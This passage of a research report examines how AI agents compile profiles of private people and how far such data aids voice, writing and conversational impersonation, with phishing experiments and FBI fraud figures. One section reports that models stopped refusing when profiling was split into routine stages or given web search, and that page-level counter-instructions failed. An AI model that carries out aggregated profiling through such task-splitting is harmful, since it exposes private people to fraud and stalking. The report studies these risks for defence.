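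Chen and colleagues had found the same complaint on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A student wrote that universities publish articles about prize-winners that include their name, course, class and photograph. When the student objected to appearing in one, a teacher responded with a pep talk. The post drew more than 13,000 likes, and the most common feeling in the 2,159 comments was helplessness.

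The researchers also asked the 60 people they surveyed to rate, from 1 to 7, how sensitive each kind of information would be if a stranger had it.

| Kind of information | Sensitivity | Average accuracy of the agent's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 7.0 | Almost no facts found |
| Finances | 7.0 | Almost no facts found |
| Location, including home address | 6.9 | 87% |
| Contact details | 6.8 | 86% |
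| Family, friends and colleagues | 6.5 | 94% |
| Career history | 4.3 | 74% |
| Accomplishments | 3.1 | 97% |

Most of the facts the agent found were therefore of the kinds people mind least. They would give an impostor posing as Maya to a bank little help with her account details, but would help one posing as her to her family a good deal, because relationships are both sensitive and easy for the agent to get right. The survey is weak evidence about the general public, because the researchers recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, and 69% of the respondents were men.

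### When models refuse

Refusal depended more on the product than on the model. Without web access, Qwen3 Coder declined 97% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao declined 70%, GPT-4o declined 10% and DeepSeek V3 declined none. When the researchers turned on search, every model they tested in that mode stopped refusing. Some of the earlier refusals may have occurred because the models couldn't look the person up and had little information to give. But Kim and colleagues also found that web tools made some services more permissive.

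Google's research product, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request, while the same model inside the custom agent refused 3%. Google had evidently put a safeguard in the product that did not apply to developers who bought direct access to the model.

Consumer AI products also refused people with a good reason to ask. Lin and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research the same task as their own agent, in a prompt that presented the work as consensual. Both products often refused, though the paper does not say how often. The researchers concluded that a consumer product's refusal is no evidence that the task is infeasible, because their own agent completed it with models that anyone could rent.

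Social media companies have also built assistants into their platforms, and Chen and colleagues asked several of these to profile users from a username. Reddit's and WeChat's declined, but most of the others complied. The researchers reported the problem to the companies whose assistants had complied, and only Feishu, a workplace platform, said it planned to address it.

### Defences that failed, and one that worked

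Chen and colleagues tested one defence that developers could use. They gave each model a standing instruction not to help identify or profile private individuals, and then ran the separate stages of their agent's work. Three of the four models refused no requests. GPT-4o refused 7% of requests at the stage where it drew conclusions from all the collected data, and none at the other stages.

The paper attributes this to the models receiving procedural tasks instead of a direct request for a profile. Judging whether a page is relevant, or extracting facts from it, is ordinary office work, so the harm of aggregation is hard to see in any single task. The only stage at which any model objected was the one where it could see the collected facts together. The only safeguard the experiment tested was a written instruction. The researchers also suggest filters that detect repeated profiling and limits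 on the rate of requests, but they did not test either.

Defences that individuals could add to their own pages worked no better. The researchers tried adding either instructions for models to ignore their task or invented facts to mislead them. Neither method disrupted more than 0.23% of attempts with any model.

The paper's measures for publishers are only proposals. Publishers could strip hidden data from photographs and documents, stop linking a person's accounts automatically, and print initials instead of full names in award notices. Removing these clues would plausibly make an agent's work harder, but nobody measured by how much. The measures also have drawbacks. For example, a prize-winner may want people to know about the prize.

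The researchers helped volunteers send erasure requests to publishers and platforms, citing the pages that the agent had found. Some of these requests got original pages and later copies removed, but the paper does not report how many succeeded. To know what to ask for, each volunteer first needed an agent to compile a profile of them.

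## How much data does a convincing imitation of someone need?

An impostor can get facts about a person from a profile, but needs samples of the person's speech or writing to sound like them. The amount needed varies widely between voice, writing and conversation. A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice that most strangers accept as the same person's. In a 2026 test, two thousand words of someone's writing produced mostly poor copies. Two attempts to imitate a person in conversation each used about ten years of private messages. It also matters who judges the imitation, since a friend may not be convinced by a reply that convinces a stranger.

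### Voice

Cloning a person's voice takes only a short recording of them because developers have already trained the model on many hours of speech by many other people. A user supplies the recording, known as a reference clip, and the model reads any text aloud in a matching voice.

Researchers usually score the match with a second model that recognises speakers. It converts each recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

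These scores depend heavily on the recognition model. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94 for the same cloned speech, each from a different recognition model. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same model's scores for real recordings.

In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score for a commercial Turkish system. They cloned four speakers from clips of different lengths and compared the results with other recordings of the same people. Average similarity was 0.56 with five seconds of speech and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Longer clips gave worse results, and with 60 seconds the output was so garbled that transcription software got nearly half the characters wrong.

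The company treats two recordings as the same speaker if they score at least 0.45. Even the five-second clones averaged above that, on what appears to be the same scale, so a voice match is weak evidence that the right person is speaking. Before making its closest copies, the company also has the voice's owner read out a random sentence, which it blocks its own service from synthesising.

Other systems need less speech. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MambaVoiceCloning* that clips of two to four seconds lowered similarity and naturalness only slightly. Mikheev and colleagues trained their system on clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds. So the useful length depends on the system.

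A few minutes of speech allow a closer copy. Saygili and colleagues used one to five minutes to adjust part of the model to the speaker, which took about two minutes of computing and raised average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77 across four speakers. Recording quality also matters. One person's clone scored higher when made from 78 seconds of speech than from nearly ten minutes, and loud background noise made the system skip between 29% and 49% of the words it was supposed to read.

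These scores don't measure whether a person would believe the clone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this with 604 listeners. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each, using a commercial service that cost as little as five dollars a month.

About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. The median listener said yes every time for two real clips of one person, and 11% of the time for two people with similar voices.

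The other listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated, so guessing would be right half the time. They recognised 61% of the clones but also labelled 33% of the real voices as AI, so when a listener suspects a call is fake, it will often be real.

Listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to keep them talking. A small follow-up with 30 people could not separate the effects of length and unscripted speech. The advice is still sensible because open questions also test what the caller knows.

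These listeners had never met the speakers. They compared a clone with a clip they had just heard, whereas Maya Lind's sister would compare it with a voice she has known for years. The study doesn't show whether that would make her harder to fool. The listeners were also concentrating on the voice, and someone who has just heard about an emergency may not be. The clones date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better.

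Recordings of a person's voice are often public. Maya's podcast clip runs for a few minutes, which is more than any of these systems needs for a basic voice clone. People who have never appeared in a public recording are much better protected.

### Faces and live video

The evidence on faces is older and less informative about impersonation. Barrington and colleagues summarise studies from 2021 to 2024, which found that people could only guess whether a head shot was real or AI-generated. Some studies found that viewers did barely better than chance with videos of people talking, but viewers of political speeches distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. They had often seen and heard the politicians before, which may have helped.

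In most of this research, viewers judged whether a face or video was real, but an impostor has to convince the recipient that the fake is a particular person. The viewers also saw finished images and recordings, while a fake on a live call has to react to what the recipient says. Fake live video can work, as it did in 2024 when a finance worker paid out $25 million after a call with a false chief financial officer, but one success doesn't show how much footage an impostor needs.

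Video generators have begun to produce a talking figure and its voice together. Mikheev and colleagues' system copies the voice from a reference clip but bases the figure's appearance on a written description, so it copies how a person sounds but not how they look. In the main test, its videos lasted between 4 and 12 seconds, and the researchers measured only the speech.

Fake faces are most often made from photographs, and Maya has several online. An impostor would first need to find the right ones, and Chen and colleagues' agent often picked photographs of the wrong person. There isn't enough evidence to estimate how many photographs or seconds of video a live impersonation takes.

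### Writing

Language models write fluently in many styles, but they are worse at copying one ordinary person's style from a few samples. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 everyday authors. A model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then wrote its own version of that text. The samples averaged about 300 to 600 words, depending on the kind of writing.

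Authorship software then compared the model's version with the original and classified them as written by the same person or not. The researchers repeated the test without samples and ran the model's text through a detector of AI-generated text. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of six models they tested.

| Kind of writing | Judged to be by the same author, without samples | Judged to be by the same author, with five samples | Passed as human-written, with five samples |
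|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% | 20% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 21% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate structured writing, such as news and email, better than informal writing. One result weakens that conclusion: the software attributed 94% of the news imitations to the author being imitated even when the model had seen none of that author's work. Each imitation covered the same content as the original, so the software was evidently responding to content as well as style.

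The samples clearly helped with email, however. A second program ranked 150 possible authors for each message. It placed the person being imitated in its top five for 60% of Gemini's imitations when Gemini had samples, and for 29% when it had none. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. The emails came from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail American regulators published after its collapse. Most people's work email is private, so an outsider would rarely have samples this good.

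*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* used public product reviews from Amazon. For each of 100 reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three of the person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, were much newer than those in the study by Wang and colleagues.

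The researchers measured style with a program that places texts by the same author close together. Two real reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. The cutoff that best separated the two groups was 0.26, so an imitation counted as a success if it was closer than that to the person's real reviews.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three models never succeeded. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked the 100 people with the most consistent style from more than 2,000.

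Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples. A comparison between the two halves of each person's own reviews found only 58 exact matches. In one case, Gemini took a complaint about getting Fitbit to add a feature and replaced the company's name with "the developers". The second prompt included an instruction not to copy, but Gemini's reviews still contained 690 exact matches.

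For five of the six models, people were easier to imitate when their own writing samples resembled each other. An unusual style made no reliable difference. A person who writes in a plain, steady way is therefore probably easier to copy than someone who is sometimes formal and sometimes careless.

### Why fooling a reader differs from fooling software

The near-zero success rate offers limited reassurance because it applies to software, which measures things readers rarely notice. Gupta and Ishihara also trained programs to identify a review's author as a human or one of the six models, and the programs were right about 87% of the time. Common contractions such as "I've" and "it's" were among the most useful clues, though a bookkeeper would not count them.

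Readers seem to recognise a person by a few obvious habits. In *Who are you?*, the paper on AI clones of specific individuals, people explained how they had recognised their friends in a text chat. Researchers sorted the explanations into twelve kinds of clue. Most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as emojis and odd spellings, signs of diligence, and signs of sociability. An imitator who gets those right may convince a reader but still leave many other traces that software could detect.

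Earlier research summarised by Gupta and Ishihara is consistent with this. In some studies, readers failed to detect imitations of individual authors. In another, imitations by GPT-4o did not get past established authorship software, though a different study reported that more elaborate attacks on such software succeeded up to 78% of the time.

If Maya always signs off her emails with the same joke, an impostor who pastes it in has not learned her style, but her colleagues may find the message more convincing. A test that counts copied phrases as failed imitation correctly measures the model's ability, but it may understate the danger to the recipient.

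Public writing samples are less important for imitating a short, routine message than a long one. The reviews in the test ran to about 700 words, which gave the software plenty to measure. A request to pay an invoice might take 40 words, which is too few for a reader or a program to learn much about style. The bookkeeper is more likely to notice that the club has never used that supplier than to notice the style.

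### Conversation with strangers and friends

An imitator can't prepare every sentence of a conversation in advance. Two studies tested imitation in conversation with far more data than anyone could find about Maya online.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages, 72,652 of them after cleaning. All five used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Some versions were trained further on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before answering, and some combined the two methods.

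The volunteer and the five imitations answered the same 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions. Judges then ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Five were strangers who had read a short profile with details of the volunteer's education and work.

The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation, and its lead over the best imitation was unlikely to be due to chance. The strangers preferred some of the imitations, the most popular of which did significantly better than the volunteer's own answers.

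The imitation that strangers liked best only looked up old messages and had no further training on them. Friends ranked imitations of that type lowest. Strangers had no way to know how the volunteer really talks, so they may have preferred fuller and more polished answers. "Fooling" a stranger here means matching the stranger's idea of a plausible person.

That is bad news for recipients who know the subject only from a profile, such as a new supplier dealing with Maya. However, even the imitations that fooled strangers were made with access to the private archive, and the study did not test whether public data would have been enough.

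Guo and colleagues gave their strongest type of imitation between one and ten years of a volunteer's message history and measured how much its wording overlapped with the volunteer's. The overlap grew until about eight years, then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because people's habits change. No human judges took part in this comparison.

*Who are you?* used an even larger archive and a live conversation. Its lead author collected 434,085 messages sent on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, about 39% of which he had written. He also took a personality test, described his writing habits and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. A system built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, another model from 2024, looked up relevant messages and wrote replies for about four cents each.

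The researchers tested it with a three-player game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with the real target and an imitator, then has to say which is which. When only humans played, in groups who knew each other well, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is little better than guessing.

In ten rounds, the AI system and a friend of the author both pretended to be him, and the interrogators, who were also his friends, chose the AI as the real author seven times. In another 20 rounds, the AI played against the author himself, and the interrogators chose the author 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. To reach the usual 5% threshold, at least nine of the ten rounds, or 15 of the 20, needed to go the same way. The second result is compatible with the AI winning from 18% to 57% of such rounds, so it does not establish whether friends can tell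 the difference.

The rules also affect how well the game's results apply to fraud. Interrogators knew that one player was an impostor, which made them more alert than most people are when they receive a message. But the rules barred personal questions that would have identified the impostor, such as what the interrogator had given the target for a birthday, which Maya's sister would be free to ask. The players instead discussed problems like how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

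The friends' comments suggest that the system overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating a slang greeting, and that it handled shared history badly. One interrogator recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but did not pursue it. In another chat, it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

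Each study imitated one person, had few judges, and used models that are now about two years old. Newer models would probably avoid some of these mistakes, particularly the repetition, but they would still need a source for the shared history.

For most people, that history is in private messages, which a web search doesn't reach. An impostor who breaks into Maya's email account gets her messages along with her address. The people she writes to have copies too, so her protection also depends on how careful they are. *Who are you?* recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages, and the other people in those conversations aren't notified.

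### Opinions and choices

Over a longer exchange, an impostor also has to guess what the subject would think or decide. Researchers study this with "digital twins", models that answer questions as a particular person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced the participants' answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

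That figure is easy to misread because people answer many questions alike, so a twin can score well by giving the common answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that twins given only demographic facts scored 74% on the same scale, so the interviews added only about ten percentage points.

A later test by Peng and colleagues, which Kinzinger and Hartmann also summarise, found an even smaller benefit from personal data. Its twins had each participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, and they predicted 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% when given just 14 demographic facts and 73.4% when given no information about the person. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged only 0.20, which means the twins were poor at predicting who would answer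 higher or lower than others.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this by dividing each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from the average

Language models predicted average answers fairly well but were bad at predicting how individuals differed from the average. In all four datasets the researchers examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's prediction for each person.

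Some deviations are noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. To measure this, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked people the same questions about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Only 6 percentage points of this came from people who tend to give higher or lower answers in general, and the other 55 were specific to a person and a question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less.

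The models recovered only about a tenth of this specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. For an impostor, finding out what Maya thinks about something is therefore far more useful than predicting it from everything else about her. Agents are good at finding her opinion if she has ever stated it in public.

On questions about support for particular policies, models recovered roughly a quarter of the specific part, compared with less than 1% on the other questions. Further training on people's answers made the predictions less specific to the person in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined.

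Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results from a long-running German household survey. They gave models up to several hundred answers per person, and the best correlation on held-back questions was 0.59. The likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same survey, so many of them were probably similar to questions whose answers the models had been given. Peng and colleagues asked about new studies, which is a harder test. Few people have published hundreds of survey answers, though a company with years of customer records might have something similar.

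These findings also suggest another explanation for the result of Casoria and Romano's prediction test. Their system picked people's first choices about twice as often as guessing would, but it could do that without any information about the individual if most people prefer the same option.

An impostor may only need to give the answers that most people in the same role would give. For example, a bookkeeper expects any treasurer to want a deposit paid on time. Details specific to the person matter when the impostor is dealing with someone who knows how that person differs from others, such as the sister who knows that Maya never lends money or always phones about anything important.

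### What Maya's public traces could support

The table applies these results to Maya. The last two columns are judgments based on the studies, because nobody has tested this kind of imitation on a swimming club.

| Imitation | Data used in the studies | What Maya has in public | Whom it might convince | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded voice message | 2 to 30 seconds of speech | A podcast clip of a few minutes | A club member who knows her voice slightly; possibly a relative, if the message is short | Anyone who calls her back on her usual number |
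| Live phone call | The same, plus answers to whatever comes up | The clip and the facts in her profile | A colleague, for a brief and routine request | Her sister, over ten minutes |
| Live video call | No reliable figure | Photographs, but no video | Unknown | Unknown |
| Short email about club business | Little, if the request is ordinary | Her role, the new pool and a few reviews | The bookkeeper who has met her twice | A colleague who knows how she normally asks for payments |
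| Long text in her style | About 2,100 words, with mostly poor results | A few reviews, in the wrong style for work | A reader who has seen little of her writing | Authorship software |
| Extended chat | About ten years of private messages | Nothing comparable | Someone who knows her only from a profile | Friends who can ask about shared memories |
| Her opinions and choices | Hundreds of survey answers, with small gains over the average | Some tastes, from her reviews | Anyone who expects a typical treasurer's answer | People who know where she differs from others |

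## Does compiled personal data make impersonation more successful?

An impostor who has found Maya Lind's podcast clip has enough speech to clone her voice, but he still has to work out whom to call, when to call and what to ask for. To find out whether the rest of her profile makes the fraud more likely to work, researchers would have to compare similar deceptions with and without the compiled facts. Several groups have done this for email, but most of the evidence for voice comes from crime reports.

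### What a profile could add

A profile could help an impostor choose a recipient, tell a plausible story and pass identity checks. It could also help the impostor choose when to act, because a request for a deposit is easier to believe in the week the new pool opens, and harder to check while Maya is away at a meet.

These uses need different amounts and kinds of data, so a longer profile isn't necessarily more useful. A single fact may be enough to choose a recipient, while a good story takes a few facts that fit together. Identity checks require particular facts, and other facts won't replace a missing account number.

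### Early experiments with tailored email

Most of the experiments concern phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information. Spear phishing tailors these messages to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a system that researched people online and then wrote to them. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Participants gave their affiliation and field and expected to receive targeted marketing.

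| Email | Tailoring | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group, about research jobs | 54% |
| Written by the AI system | Individual, from a compiled profile | 54% |
| Written by the AI system, with human corrections | Individual, from a compiled profile | 56% |

The system's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people, contained little useful information for 8%, and described the wrong person for 4%. Researching and writing to one person with the system cost about four cents. The same work took the researchers 34 minutes by hand.

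The experts matched the 54% click rate with one email that suited any student or researcher, so a well-chosen topic and better writing could explain the whole increase from 12%, without any effect from profiling. But with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is around 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a sizeable benefit from the profiles. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment and reports the same click rates.

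Heiding also worked with the news agency Reuters to test nine chatbot-written phishing emails on 108 older Americans. About 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication. The test did not compare tailored emails with generic ones, so it does not show whether emails based on personal profiles would have fooled more people.

### A test on 7,741 university employees

The best evidence comes from a German university that let researchers add an experiment to its regular security training. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware compiled a profile from up to five web pages and used it to write an email, at a cost of about three cents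 per person.

Of the employees sent a tailored email, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.7% of those sent a generic email written by a model and 4.1% of those sent a generic email written by hand. According to the paper, tailoring almost triples the click rate.

That comparison is imperfect because everyone who got a tailored email had public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The 600 people who got a generic email and did have public information clicked more often than the rest of the generic group.

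| Public information about the recipient | Tailored email | Generic email, by a model | Generic email, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%, so tailoring somewhat less than doubled the rate. Part of that increase may come from the topics, since the tailored emails offered things like conference invitations, while the generic ones were about a survey or a password.

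Tailoring made almost no difference for the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles so much that the personal details became less noticeable. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the emails reused 17% of the words in the longest profiles and 18% in the others. People with long public records may also be warier of flattering invitations from strangers.

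A researcher with expertise in phishing also wrote individual emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the models. The researcher spent five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each person, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. Since the data were the same, the difference between 10% and 24% must come mainly from how the writer used them. The models were small, and current ones would probably come much closer to the researcher's rate. The university had also warned its employees to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates.

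### Which details help and which backfire

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. GPT-4o wrote the emails using facts that 180 American workers provided about their jobs. The workers, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Said they would open the link |
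|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The percentages are for people who said they would click, so they don't predict how many would do so in a real inbox. Comparing the levels is more useful, and only the fourth level differed clearly from the first.

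The coworker's name seems to account for most of that difference. At the fourth level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a stranger who mentioned the coworker, and people said they would click on 47.3% of those. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58 emails, which is lower than for emails that mentioned just the workplace. But the model selected which emails would mention the coworker, and 58 is a small number, so this evidence is only suggestive.

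Personal details that didn't fit made emails less convincing. One participant rejected an email that asked for lesson plans because their job involved none. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 109 described it as a reason for doubt. An impostor whose agent confuses two people called Maya Lind could therefore do worse than one who sends a vague message. The means of contact mattered too. Of 62 comments about it, 58 were negative, for example because the participant would expect a phone call or a Teams message instead.

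Tailoring may also delay warnings to other people by making recipients less likely to report the email. Among people who would not click, the share who would report it fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while more said they would delete it.

### Emails that nobody received

Some large numbers in this field are counts of generated text and don't measure human behaviour. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpearMail, a collection of 14,672 emails that language models wrote for 681 people with public profiles. The study used the emails to test existing filters, several of which performed poorly, but did not measure whether the 681 people would have believed them.

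Liu and colleagues' own filter caught 86.4% of the emails with an identity check. The check identifies the organisation an email appears to come from and compares it with the sender's actual address. A profile doesn't help an impostor pass, because knowing more about the recipient doesn't change the sender's address. But the filter would miss an email sent from Maya's real account, and Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their test.

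### Whose profile was it?

All these systems compiled or used facts about the recipient. Most of the senders were invented, such as a research coordinator or a conference organiser. Even when GPT-4o had the name of a real coworker, it never wrote an email in that person's name. None of the experiments tested whether a profile of Maya helps someone impersonate her to people who know her.

The results apply well to an impostor who profiles the club's bookkeeper to learn which request she would find normal. A profile of Maya has to be more accurate, because the bookkeeper can compare it with what she knows. Correct details about Maya might help the impostor more, since few strangers would know them, but the bookkeeper would also spot a wrong one more easily.

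Getting someone to click a link is also easier than getting them to send money. Opening a link takes a second and feels harmless, while paying a new supplier may involve a form, a second signature or a call to Maya. The experiments show that tailored facts can make people take an impostor's message seriously, at least by email. They don't measure how often the fraud then succeeds, which nobody could ethically test by stealing from people.

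### What the FBI's loss figures measure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received roughly a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 were related to AI, with losses of about $893 million.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
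| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $798 million |

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a business contact's account, usually to redirect a payment. This is the closest match to an impostor who writes to Maya's bookkeeper. Victims also reported losing over $5 million to "distress" calls, a type of romance and confidence fraud in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Together, these two kinds of fraud make up about 4% of the AI-related losses. Investment fraud makes up 71%, and the FBI describes it mainly as mass conversations with strangers and fake celebrity endorsements, which don't require a profile of a private person.

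These figures can't show whether compiled profiles played a role. A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI, so a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading would count even if its promoters never used a language model. The figures also don't separate criminals who researched their victims from those who contacted people at random, so even a perfect count of AI crimes wouldn't answer the question.

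The true losses are probably higher, because many victims don't report fraud and those who do may not realise that AI was involved. A victim may suspect a voice clone after speaking to the real relative, but can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or an AI did the research. This might help explain why only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. The FBI also cites the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion as evidence that victims overlook AI, but that gap would exist even if most investment fraud didn't involve AI.

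The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate and the federation's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. The AI estimate therefore appears to be the FBI's figure scaled up, in which case it adds no independent evidence about AI.

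SIM swaps are one category where facts can help an impersonator who lacks a convincing voice. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to another phone, often by posing as that person. The phone company, like a bank clerk who has never heard Maya's voice, may not recognize an impostor, so the criminal mainly needs the right answers. People reported 971 cases and $17 million in losses, and only 14 of the complaints mentioned AI. But the answers may come from stolen data as easily as from public pages, and Chen and colleagues' agent found almost no financial facts.

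### Four impersonations of particular people

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser, an officer at the sheriff's office. Moser's rank is unclear, because Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, calls both him and Chris Blackmon sheriff, while the local report behind the story refers to a captain. The impostors also used Moser's picture. Cole describes the call as part of a wave of scams that threaten people with arrest over a warrant or missed jury duty. Nobody has said where the voice sample came from, but the impostors needed little more than that sample, a photograph and a phone number. They didn't need an agent to compile anything, because almost anyone in the county could have been the recipient.

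The same is true of the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in June 2025. An impostor used AI-generated voice and text messages on Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that reached the press the next month. Hours of Rubio's speech are online, and it was obvious whom a secretary of state might contact. Getting the recipients' contact details was presumably the difficult part. An agent might have helped with that, but there is no public evidence that one did.

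A case from February 2026 probably depended more on background knowledge. Cole reports that impostors cloned the managing partner of a law firm, and a private bank transferred $108 million. The impostors presumably had to know which bank would act on the partner's word and what kind of payment would seem normal. An agent could find the partner's voice and role, but a firm's dealings with its bank are rarely public, so the most useful facts may have come from a stolen mailbox or an insider.

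Timing mattered most in the last case, which the FBI describes without mentioning AI. In August 2025, people about to complete a house purchase wired more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account after getting an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The bank was able to hold the full amount. The impostors knew who the lawyers were and when the money was due. An agent limited to public pages would have struggled to find these details, which are usually found in private correspondence.

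So none of the four cases shows that an agent's compiling was necessary. However, they are a poor sample of impersonation, because they became known only when the subject was prominent or the sum was large, and impersonating prominent people takes the least research. A compiled profile should matter most for someone like Maya, whose contacts and routines a stranger doesn't know. But if a fraud cost her club $2,000, investigators would probably never look closely enough to learn how the impostor prepared.

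### Harm without fraud

A stalker may need only the profile, without imitating anyone. He could use Maya's address and training times to work out where to wait. The evidence that compiling data contributes to harm is more direct for stalking than for fraud, because the stalker uses the compiled facts themselves and doesn't have to convince anyone. Chen and colleagues' agent got most location facts right, including home addresses.

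The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, up from 11,672 the year before. Of these, 763 mentioned AI, a slightly higher share than for complaints overall. The totals don't show how many offenders had compiled data, or how many already knew the victim and didn't need to. Financial loss is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. The average reported loss was about $1,300 for a harassment complaint and $123,000 for business email compromise, but a person who has to move house because of a stalker may well be worse off than a company that loses a payment.

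Impersonation can also be a form of harassment. An impostor might write abuse in Maya's name, or invite strangers to her home. In April 2025, the FBI warned about "swatting", in which someone reports a false emergency to send armed police to a victim's address. The caller needs the address and a story, and may pose as the victim.

To damage someone's reputation, a fake has to convince many people, but only for a short time. In January 2024, a recording spread online that appeared to capture the principal of a high school near Baltimore making racist and antisemitic remarks. He was put on leave and received threats before police concluded that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI. A colleague wouldn't need an agent to learn how the principal talked or which remarks would do the most damage at that school. An agent could give a stranger some of that knowledge, so more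 people may be able to attempt such a fake, even if those closest to the victim would still make the most convincing ones.

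## How does mosaic theory decide when a collection reveals more than its parts?

American courts have applied versions of mosaic theory to government secrets, criminal records and police tracking, but they have never found a reliable way to tell when a collection is large enough to deserve protection that its pieces lack. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided to protect phone location data no matter how little of it the police obtain, rather than set a threshold.

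### Secrets that an adversary could piece together

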